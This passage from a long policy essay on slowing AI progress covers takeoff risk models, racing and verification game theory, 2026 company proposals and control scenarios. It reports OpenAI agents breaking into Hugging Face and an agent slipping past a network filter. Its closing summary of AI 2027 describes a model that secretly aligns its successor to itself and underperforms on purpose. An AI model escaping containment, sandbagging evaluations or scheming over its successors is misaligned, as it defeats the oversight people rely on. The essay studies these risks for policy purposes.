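| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare compute into safety | 0.69 | 13% | 100% | 8% at 0.69, 2% at 1 |
| Learn for 12 months, then return to 5 per cent on safety | 1.08 | 4.7% | 51% | 9% at 1, with the ceiling broken |
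| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40 per cent into safety | 1 | 4.1% | 52% | 8% at 1 |

Customers would therefore lose much less if the government could rule out low productivity. They would lose 4.1 per cent of what AI services would be worth to them over five years if it knew that productivity was at least 1, compared with 13 per cent if it had to allow for productivity as low as 0.69.

The five-year losses look small because AI services become much more valuable later. At full speed, the first two years provide only about 7 per cent of the five-year total. Under the safest policy, customers would receive nothing for thirty months, and it is hard to see how a company without customers could keep doubling its compute. Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate under every rule and lists this among the model's limitations.

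The low risks in the table result from the policy as well as the ceiling. A company that stayed exactly at the ceiling for all thirty months would satisfy the rule and still have a 77 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

None of these percentages estimates the real danger. The eighteen months, the 75 and 40 per cent, the three companies and the year of permitted delay are all one group's judgments, and Gan chose most of the other inputs to illustrate the model. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. Gan got the 8.3 per cent by assuming that a year's pause at the start caused the fall from 75 to 40 per cent. The 8.3 per cent corresponds to an s of about 1 in Bostrom's model, which is the fastest safety progress in the worked examples based on his formula, and it comes from only 5 per cent of a company's compute.

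Other people put the danger much lower. Gan cites a forecasting group that gave a 25 per cent chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. These lower estimates don't change the minimum productivity, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion to the danger. If the ceiling stayed the same, the promises would be easier to keep.

The policy also depends on early research remaining useful for later models. If half the knowledge became obsolete during the takeoff, the productivity needed for the safest policy would be 2.2 times the theoretical minimum, instead of 1.2 times. It may then be better to delay a pause. If later models also made safety research three times as productive, the best time to begin a twelve-month pause would be about nine months into the takeoff. That pause would leave a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe, only slightly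 lower than the 30 per cent with an immediate pause.

### If safety research is slow

A ceiling fixes the level of danger, but the delay it causes depends on productivity. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling delays AI by 12 months at the assumed productivity, by 25 months at half of it and by 52 at a quarter. A rival could catch up long before 52 months had passed. Minimum shares, pauses and lags fix the dates instead, so a government would know how long the delay was but not how much safety it added.

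The delay might even make things worse. If safety research achieved nothing, minimum shares that stretched the takeoff to thirty months would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company would run each dangerous model for longer. A lag of 21 months, which causes the same one-year delay, would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the extra time would come near the end.

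A year's pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learned anything. The early models are not very dangerous, and compute keeps growing during the pause, so the company would pass through the dangerous stages faster afterwards. This result depends on step risk rising only in proportion to speed. If rushing made each step more dangerous, the extra compute could make the period after the pause worse.

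Gan also tries ten assumptions about how safety research works. Minimum shares lower the chance of catastrophe in all ten, by 15 to 71 points, and so does a pause that moves the freed compute into safety research, by 21 to 68 points. Results for a lag range from 12 points worse to 36 points better, and those for the ceiling, the AI Futures Project's preferred rule, range from 24 points worse to 74 points better. In Gan's version of the ceiling, the company slows down only when it reaches the ceiling, and by then its models are already dangerous.

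The AI Futures Project wants most of the delay to come late because more capable AI would help more with safety research. Gan agrees that a late delay is worthwhile if safety research becomes more productive as AI improves. Whether it does is still an open question, and the merit of Bostrom's late pause depends on the answer.

### Whose compute should pay for safety

Extra compute for safety research has to come from customers or from capability research. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan compares how much customers would lose in each case. If the compute comes from customers, they get less service now, but better models arrive on time. If it comes from capability research, customers wait longer for every better model, and also for the chips that the company will no longer need for research once the takeoff is over.

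The answer therefore depends on how many of those chips customers can eventually use. In Gan's main scenario, it is better to take compute from customers if they will have more than 63.5 per cent of it after the takeoff. If they will have less, capability research should contribute too. The case for cutting research is also stronger if it already uses most of a company's compute, because the cut then causes little delay. One leading company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, and on those figures it is better to take compute from capability research.

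In the model, if customers give up services worth about two months of what they would have received during the takeoff, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, with no delay to any AI model. Most of the sacrifice comes near the beginning, when the knowledge gained protects the most later models. Slowing capability research as well lowers the chance by less than one more percentage point. By contrast, compared with Gan's full-speed company, the AI Futures Project's minimum shares raise the customers' share from 45 to 70 per cent and cut capability research from 50 to 5 per cent.

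### Learning whether a technology is dangerous

The government in Gan's model knows how dangerous each AI system would be without protection. Economists have also modeled technologies whose dangers nobody knows in advance. In these models, going slowly is useful even if no one does safety research.

Suppose that over the next ten years a new technology would bring benefits worth 10 a year if it is safe, or do damage worth 6 a year if it is harmful. The two are equally likely, and nobody can withdraw the technology after adopting it. Adopting it everywhere today has an expected value of 20. If people would learn within a year whether it is safe, even without using it, it is better to wait and adopt it only if it is safe, which has an expected value of 45. If they could learn this only by using it, they could adopt it at a tenth of full scale for a year and then decide whether to expand, which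 has an expected value of 42.5.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2024) models a society that learns about a technology's risks as time passes. According to Gan's summary, adoption should be gradual while society learns. Other models, in which people learn by using the technology, generally favour faster adoption.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. A company decides how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad, and it can't scale back. The company may know more than the regulator, and may ignore some of the harm to others or take an unusually large share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know what the company will learn or exactly what it wants, so it looks for the rule whose worst-case result is best.

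They prove that this rule is an adaptive speed limit. At each date the regulator sets a maximum level for the technology, raises it as evidence comes in, and imposes no penalty below it. The regulator needn't worry about a company that stays below the limit, because the company is waiting in case bad news arrives, and its caution also benefits the public. If the technology has a finite number of levels, this is also the only optimal rule that the regulator would never have a reason to replace partway through. The result still holds if people can also make a harmful technology safe over time.

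The proof supports a type of rule but doesn't set the limit, which the regulator has to work out from its own beliefs about the danger. The regulator must also be able to measure the level of the technology and stop the company from exceeding the limit. Both are difficult with AI.

### The proposals of 30 November 2026

On 30 November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI published proposals within hours of each other. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), starts from the view that the danger depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, rather than being a fixed probability. It then sets out five principles for a law that would apply to companies at or near the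 frontier. The details in the table come from Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Require companies to assess the risks when they start training a frontier model and when they first use it internally, as well as when they release it, and to disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and audits | Have a government agency or approved outsiders test models, and let the authorities stop their release, training or internal use if the risk to society is unacceptable |
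| Embedded evaluators | Give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees |
| Waiting period | Make companies wait about 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve the next generation, with the option for regulators to extend the wait |
| Standards that rise with capability | Let the authorities stop the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards are too weak for what it can do |

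Federal law would set a minimum standard, so states could often be stricter. A company that followed the rules would still be liable for damage it caused through negligence.

The waiting period would limit the pace of recursive self-improvement. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away, according to the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). People would use the time to test the new model and improve its security. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) reports that Amodei would allow narrow exceptions for safety and alignment tests.

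In Ord's terms, this sets a minimum generation time, so growth could not become infinite. A 60-day wait would allow at most six rounds of the improvement loop a year, and a 90-day wait at most four. The people checking each model would also have longer than the five weeks that a tenfold speed-up might leave them. But each round could still bring a very large gain, and older models could keep doing research during the wait. The law would also have to define "much more capable", or companies could split one big improvement into several small ones to avoid the wait. The AI Futures Project's lag is at least three times as long and applies to every model.

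Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait on its own models, which would allow up to 26 cycles a year. It has also delayed its next big training run by at least six weeks. The trial may show whether a company can keep a new model out of capability research while using it for safety, the distinction inspectors would find hardest to check.

Amodei rejects a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some safety experts think his proposals would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have instead proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts more than argues that all will go well if everyone does their job. Mowshowitz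 accepts that careful work solves most problems with today's systems, but thinks even Anthropic's standards are far from good enough for superintelligence.

OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, want the industry to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and to raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. They argue that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand it, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Although Amodei uses the term "speed limit", OpenAI's rising cap is closer than his proposal to what Koh and Sanguanmoo mean by it.

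Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator must be able to measure the level of the technology. OpenAI suggests doing this mainly with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. If a model has a perplexity of ten, its prediction of the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options, so a lower figure is better. Altman and Brockman call perplexity the closest thing they have to a model's IQ. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model does.

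Perplexity has serious weaknesses for this purpose. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki acknowledges that companies' perplexity figures are hard to compare and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay under a perplexity limit and still make its models much more capable. Perplexity also doesn't measure how far a model exceeds people, which the limit is supposed to control. OpenAI has published its own results, but it calculated them with internal code, so nobody outside the company can check them. Its proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

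## Whether competing companies and states can hold a slower pace

Without an enforcer, a slower pace lasts only while each competitor prefers to keep to it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses invented values for two rival countries to show why they might not. If both pause, each gets 2.5. If both press ahead, each gets 1.0, because the race is dangerous and expensive. If only one presses ahead, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Each country does better by pressing ahead whatever its rival does, so both press ahead and get 1.0 instead of 2.5.

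Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes that the competition over AI is one. Whether it is depends on the payoffs. If pressing ahead alone were likely enough to kill the winner too, it would be worth less than the 2.5 each country gets when both pause, and a country that trusted its rival to pause would also pause. Models of the race differ mainly in how much danger a competitor can remove by slowing down and how much it can observe about its rivals.

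### More competitors, and more knowledge about them

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity between the teams, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

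Capability varies at random between zero and a maximum, μ. When μ is small, a team can make up for almost any lack of skill by cutting precautions. Each team chooses the safety level that suits it best, given what the others do. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| μ | Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
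| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. The exception is in the last two rows, where skill matters most. If each team knows only its own capability, five teams are slightly safer than two, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

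A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to drop precautions, so information adds danger. In this model, the race is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, because they can't tell whether it is close. When skill and enmity are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. But the teams in the model choose their precautions once and can't respond to what the others do.

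*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competitors make the race more dangerous. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom. If more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of the total on speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the winner should expect to lose more than it gains from reaching AGI.

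For example, suppose AGI carries a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe whichever firm builds it. Every firm loses 10 in a catastrophe; otherwise, the firm that built AGI gains 4 and the others gain nothing. The expected value of winning is then 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 10, or −0.2, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But losing to a rival is worse, with an expected value of −3. As Dziuda puts it in a UChicago Harris article (2026), the firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

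Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but if there are fewer firms than the critical number, it can also make AGI safer, because the firms can do more safety work. Limiting chips in such a market could therefore make AGI less safe. A firm that convincingly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, a catastrophe hurts every competitor equally, so the risk doesn't affect when they deploy or deter them from racing, however bad the catastrophe would be. That is plausible if somebody else would soon deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, but less so for a leader far enough ahead that its own caution lowers the danger for a while. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can even cause delay, because firms may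 hold back so that their rivals discover the risks first.

### When restraint sustains itself

Competitors have more reason to hold back if they can observe and respond to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a full stop to a common top speed. Safety knowledge advances steadily at a fraction g of that top speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once the more advanced firm exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, and the hazard may rise as the gap widens. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a lower rate β with its rival's.

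The result depends on how the hazard of racing, which they summarise in a single number, compares with two thresholds:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

If both firms slow to the speed of safety research, each loses growth from its own capability but is harmed less by its rival's capability. The lower threshold is the net loss. A leader that slows down alone takes the full loss, which is the upper threshold.

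Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the hazard thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms race and can't sustain a permanent slowdown. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and restraint are both stable, and what each firm does depends on what it expects of the other. Above 1, racing forever is no longer stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Faster safety research makes restraint easier by lowering both thresholds, which would fall to 0.1 and 0.2 if g were 0.9.

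In this model, restraint means that the leader stops and lets the follower catch up, and then both advance no faster than safety research. If safety research is already too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing, even when the hazard would have justified restraint earlier.

Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide new models before deploying them can build a lead before its rival responds. With the same figures, a discount rate of 3 and a hazard that stays constant beyond the safe level, restraint holds at a hazard of 0.9 only if firms can hide their progress for less than about 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.7, the limit is about 0.20. Transparency therefore matters most when the danger is moderate, since above the upper threshold restraint can hold however long firms can hide their progress.

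This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous. But in their model, teams that learn the race is close can only respond by cutting precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that learn a rival has sped up can speed up too, which gives the rival a reason not to speed up. Independent evaluators inside AI companies should therefore help if their findings reach competitors in time for them to respond.

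Fudenberg and Koh's model makes restraint too easy by assuming that safety knowledge grows by itself. Real companies have to use chips and staff for safety that they could use for speed, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume. But the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and people who also cared about everyone else would find restraint easier. Nobody has measured the hazard or the thresholds for real companies. A company that believes the danger is small will behave as if it were below the lower threshold, whatever the actual danger is.

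### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that China would take the lead. In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimated that Chinese AI was six to seven months behind American AI, and that it would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if Chinese companies could not follow American work.

The smaller figure comes mainly from Epoch, which found an average lag of about seven months between public releases. ChinaTalk would add about two months, because American companies often keep their best models internal for longer. The larger figure builds on an estimate by IFP. The leading American companies have about sixteen times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and on past trends that alone should give them a lead of about thirteen months. IFP estimates that Chinese companies recover about six and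 a half of those months through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. ChinaTalk puts the advantage of following somewhat higher, because Chinese companies can also copy proven methods, buy older training data cheaply, and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets.

If these estimates are right, part of China's progress would slow along with America's. If American companies waited another six months before releasing each new model, Chinese companies would have nothing newer to copy in the meantime, so the gap between the two might stay the same or even widen. But this delay would not slow American research, so it isn't really pacing.

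Limits on computing power would reduce the American lead, but by less than one might expect, because each step up in capability takes several times as much computing as the last. IFP's sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, each worth a little over three months. If American companies halved the computing they use for capability research, and Chinese companies still closed half of the remaining gap, the lead would fall from about six and a half months to about five. A tenfold cut, like the one from 50 to 5 per cent in the AI Futures Project's minimum shares, would leave about one month. ChinaTalk's conclusion that America would probably keep its lead therefore looks reasonable if the limits are moderate, but less secure if they are severe.

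ChinaTalk, citing Epoch's Anson Ho, disputes the counterargument that Chinese companies simply use their chips better. It sees little reason to expect companies with fewer chips to find better methods faster, since they can run fewer experiments. A more serious weakness is that the estimate for distillation relies on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model, and may soon be out of date. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding a model's reasoning does little to protect its work as a coding agent, because customers still see which files it edits and which tests it runs. If the safeguards hold, China would fall further behind, but American delays would then do less to slow it.

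The US and China may be pursuing different AI strategies. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) argues that the word "race" oversimplifies those strategies, and that China leads in AI for physical machines. But ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that the cofounder of the Chinese company Z.ai predicted in June that China would match Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. It also discusses whether Beijing would then license such models, tightly restrict them or let them spread. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the safety rules proposed in America would cost companies little. That is probably true of rules that require publishing safety policies and testing for dangerous abilities, but those rules would not slow anyone down much.

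A follower also gains less from copying as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind therefore needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, so they aren't independent evidence for its view. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race, 29 per cent if only the leader pauses for a year to do safety research, and 27 per cent if both do.

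Other American rules could make the world less safe while China races. A ceiling on risk lowers the risk from the leader's own models from 75 to 65 per cent, but raises the total risk from 80 to 97 per cent. A required lag raises the total to 87 per cent. Both rules slow the leader late in the takeoff, which gives the follower time to catch up with dangerous models of its own. Minimum shares of compute spread the delay more evenly and lower the total risk to 41 per cent.

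All these totals assume that the first country to complete its takeoff can end the danger from the other, perhaps by some defensive intervention. If both countries pause for two years, the chance of catastrophe is 7 per cent with this assumption and 79 per cent without it.

### How long an agreement could last

If both countries agree to pause, each needs to be able to catch the other cheating in time. A 1989 American assessment of how to verify START, a treaty limiting strategic nuclear weapons, distinguished between gathering information, judging whether a violation matters, and having countermeasures ready in time. For AI, Gan suggests that countries declare their large data centres, keep training records that inspectors can audit, and agree on inspection procedures. How well this would work is an open technical question. Inspections can also make a country less secure by revealing its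 secrets, a risk that Gan's model leaves out.

The chance of detection doesn't have to be high to deter cheating. With the values given at the start, a country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't notice in time, and 1.0 if the rival notices and restarts. A 32 per cent chance of getting caught reduces the average to 2.5, the same as the country gets by keeping the agreement. But the rival has to notice within the response window, the time it has left before the cheating country overtakes it.

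The time inspectors have to detect a secret programme shrinks during the pause, even if nobody cheats. Neither country's models improve, but both countries keep adding computing power, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. Keeping the same chance of detecting it then takes more inspection work, which costs more.

| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Value of the agreement to each country, after paying for monitoring |
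|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, monitoring would cost so much that each country would do better to race and receive a payoff of 1.0. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, neither country would sign. The agreement would last only 10.9 months if computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, or if a country needed two months to restart its own programme. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and the agreement could not begin.

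These dates come from invented values and are not forecasts, but they suggest how to make an agreement last longer. If inspectors also verify that both countries do the same safety research, cooperation becomes safer and so more valuable, and the agreement can last 25.5 months. Slowing the growth of the chip supply should also help, because growing compute shortens the window.

Deterrence also requires a believable threat to restart the race. The 18.9-month figure is based on governments seeing milder dangers than those in the takeoff model. At the model's own level of danger, a race at the beginning would be so deadly that the leader would rather let a cheating follower go ahead than race against it. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it. After about six months of safety research, a race would be survivable enough to make the threat believable, but by about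 ten months monitoring would cost too much.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

The employees' open letter of July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI. It asked for help developing the tools needed to pace automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement would help create "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Such common knowledge could matter in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where each firm does what it expects the other to do.

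OpenAI was the first to pause some training. On 18 August, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). The Press Trust of India (2026) reported a wider pause in late September. An agent in training had got past a network filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI then paused all other training of its most capable models that involved the use of tools. It said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards. These pauses interrupted work, but OpenAI was responding to failures of control and had not agreed on a pace with anyone.

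On 12 September, between the two pauses, Amodei published the essay calling for slower progress. He wanted independent evaluators inside companies, coordination across the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same (ANI, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary (ETV Bharat, 2026), and President Trump rejected new guardrails. The other chief executives gave up nothing by agreeing with the essay, and the evaluators would make a slowdown easier to check but would not cause one.

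On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force. At a meeting on 3 December, administration officials and the companies set dates for carrying it out (CNA, 2026). By 31 December the companies are to form internal teams, hire external auditors, and announce how they will monitor their models' alignment. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance. None of these commitments limits how fast a company may improve its models.

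Anthropic had gone further three days before that meeting. It postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* (2026) reports that Amodei said no specific security breach had caused the decision, and that the delay could last longer if safety work did not go well enough. UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic also delayed some releases and the full internal use of one advanced model, and that it is moving more than a hundred additional employees to safety and security. Of all these steps, the postponement comes closest to one competitor deliberately slowing down. Six weeks matters because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But research continues on a smaller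 scale, and Anthropic can end the delay at any time.

Critics see commercial motives behind such moves. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping the rules to serve one's own business. Albergotti (2025), who reported the accusation in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Clark and Amodei were sincere. He also quoted Liron Shapira, a safety commentator who accepted that Anthropic's staff were sincere but called the company hypocritical for building what it warns about. Other critics of pacing say government intervention might mainly protect the profits of companies already at the top.

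A company that asks for regulation can be sincere and still stand to gain from it. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may want common rules to relieve the pressure on them to sacrifice safety. In his model, fewer competitors also make the race safer, so a law that kept new companies out could protect both the public and the profits of the companies that asked for it. The content of a proposal is therefore weak evidence of the motive behind it. Accepting a disadvantage before rivals have to, as Anthropic did with its delay, is better evidence, though stronger security also protects Anthropic's models from thieves and competitors.

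### Technological inevitability and the ozone treaty

Vinge held that a ban only means somebody else gets the technology. This is a form of technological determinism, the view that technologies arrive whatever people decide. In 2024, Aschenbrenner similarly called the hope for an international treaty on AI safety "fanciful".

Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, disputed this view in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She listed valuable technologies that people have held back, including human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear power, and noted that countries have sometimes done so without a treaty. She also argued that an AI race is not an ordinary arms race, because winning it may kill the winner. Her examples show that people can slow a useful technology, but they are weaker evidence about AI, because few of those technologies had large companies competing to sell them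 when the restraint began.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a harder test because companies sold them worldwide for refrigerators, foams and sprays. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that these gases would damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978 without waiting for other countries, but world demand later grew again because of other uses. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production by half over about a decade. They soon changed this to a complete phase-out, and every country eventually joined.

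The treaty's terms gave countries reasons to join. Members could not trade CFCs with countries that stayed outside, and poorer countries got more time to comply and, later, money. Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett's argument that environmental treaties work when their terms make it in each country's own interest to join and comply. Commercial motives also helped. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had resisted regulation but supported international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell substitutes. Critics could have called this regulatory capture, but the limits still helped protect the ozone layer.

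A refrigerator works about as well with another gas, but more capable AI has no such substitute, and a company that gives it up can only keep selling its existing models. Secret production of a banned gas is also easier to detect than secret AI development, because the gas escapes into the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Another team later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The treaty survived several years of undetected cheating because the ozone layer changes slowly, but in Gan's main example a country has at most twelve months to respond.

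## Published scenarios in which control is kept

No government has yet held AI to a chosen pace, so the fullest accounts of a controlled singularity are hypothetical scenarios. Each uncertain step added to a scenario makes it less likely to happen exactly as written. If ten independent steps are each 80 per cent likely, the chance that all of them happen is only about 11 per cent. But the author of a detailed scenario has to say who makes each decision and what happens next. Readers can then compare scenarios by who sets the pace, what stops a runaway acceleration, how human values enter, and which step has the least support.

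### Cleverer people

Vinge thought nobody could stop the singularity, but his 1993 lecture describes a way for people to take part in it, which he called intelligence amplification. Engineers would improve the combination of a person and a computer instead of building a separate mind. He suggested entering human-computer teams in chess tournaments, making computers usable away from a desk, and eventually linking them to the nervous system. He expected intelligence amplification to be much easier than pure AI, because human brains already contain solutions to the hardest design problems.

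Nobody sets the pace on this route, and progress is slowed only by the need to include a person in each improvement. Enhanced people would bring their own values with them. Vinge had hoped the route would prove clearly safer than AI, but he concluded only that it was worth considering and might give people more options. One of his informal reviewers warned that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also pointed out that human instincts evolved under deadly competition, so a mind built from scratch might be gentler than an enhanced human one.

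The route also assumes that people will remain useful partners as the machines improve, and chess suggests they may not. For some years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a good player with a program could beat a program alone, but programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little. A company whose AIs could do research without human partners would probably overtake one that insisted on keeping humans involved. Yudkowsky and Soares favour enhancing people first, which avoids this problem only if everyone holds back AI in the meantime.

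### A machine that stops other machines

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a way to delay the singularity that would not depend on rivals restraining themselves. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012), a reply to Chalmers, he describes an AI somewhat more intelligent than people that would prevent anyone from building a much more intelligent one. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world and control a large number of robots.

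The nanny's builders would give it fixed goals. It would help to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and block technologies that threatened this work. It would avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals or quickly raising its own intelligence. Within 200 years, it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI. Goertzel argued only that such a machine was plausible and that people might come to want one as other technologies grew more dangerous.

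Goertzel's AI nanny would largely solve the enforcement problem, because no company or country could secretly race ahead of it. It would also avoid a long chain of handovers, since it would not keep redesigning itself. But its builders would have to align it correctly before giving it power over the whole world. Goertzel suggested that a nanny "somewhat" more intelligent than humans might be as far above us as we are above apes, and people would find it very hard to check its aims.

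If the nanny's goals contained a mistake, the inhibition that kept them stable would preserve it, leading directly to value lock-in. The rule about strong majorities is a weak safeguard because the nanny itself would predict what people would oppose. Hanson's objection to the enforcer of a long reflection also applies to the nanny.

### A smooth curve

Sam Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) describes a takeoff with neither a guardian nor a treaty. He wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that it was so far much less strange than one might expect. He thought 2026 would probably bring systems that could produce new insights, and 2027 might bring robots able to work in the real world. He expected each wonder to soon become routine. He acknowledged that AI was already helping with AI research, and expected robots to build other robots. But he described all of this as one smooth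 exponential curve, which looks vertical looking ahead and flat looking back.

Altman suggested that the best path might have two steps. People would first solve alignment, so that they could reliably get AI systems to work towards what people collectively want in the long term. They would then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without concentrating it in any person, company or country. Users would have a lot of freedom within broad limits that society decided on, and he wanted discussion of those limits to start soon.

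The essay gives no reason why a smooth curve would be slow enough to manage. Capability that doubles every month follows as smooth a curve as capability that doubles every two years. Altman also doesn't say who would wait, or who would make them wait, if superintelligence were ready before alignment was. The rising limit on superintelligence that he and Brockman proposed in November 2026 would partly address this. Between his two steps, only the companies that built superintelligence would have it. They would hold the concentrated power he wants to avoid, and would have to give it up voluntarily unless a government forced them to.

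### A vote in October 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed forecast of an intelligence explosion, with two endings. In both, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads a Chinese one, DeepCent, by about two months. OpenBrain's latest model, Agent-4, secretly plans to align its successor to itself. An older model notices that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to it, which suggests that it had been doing them badly on purpose.

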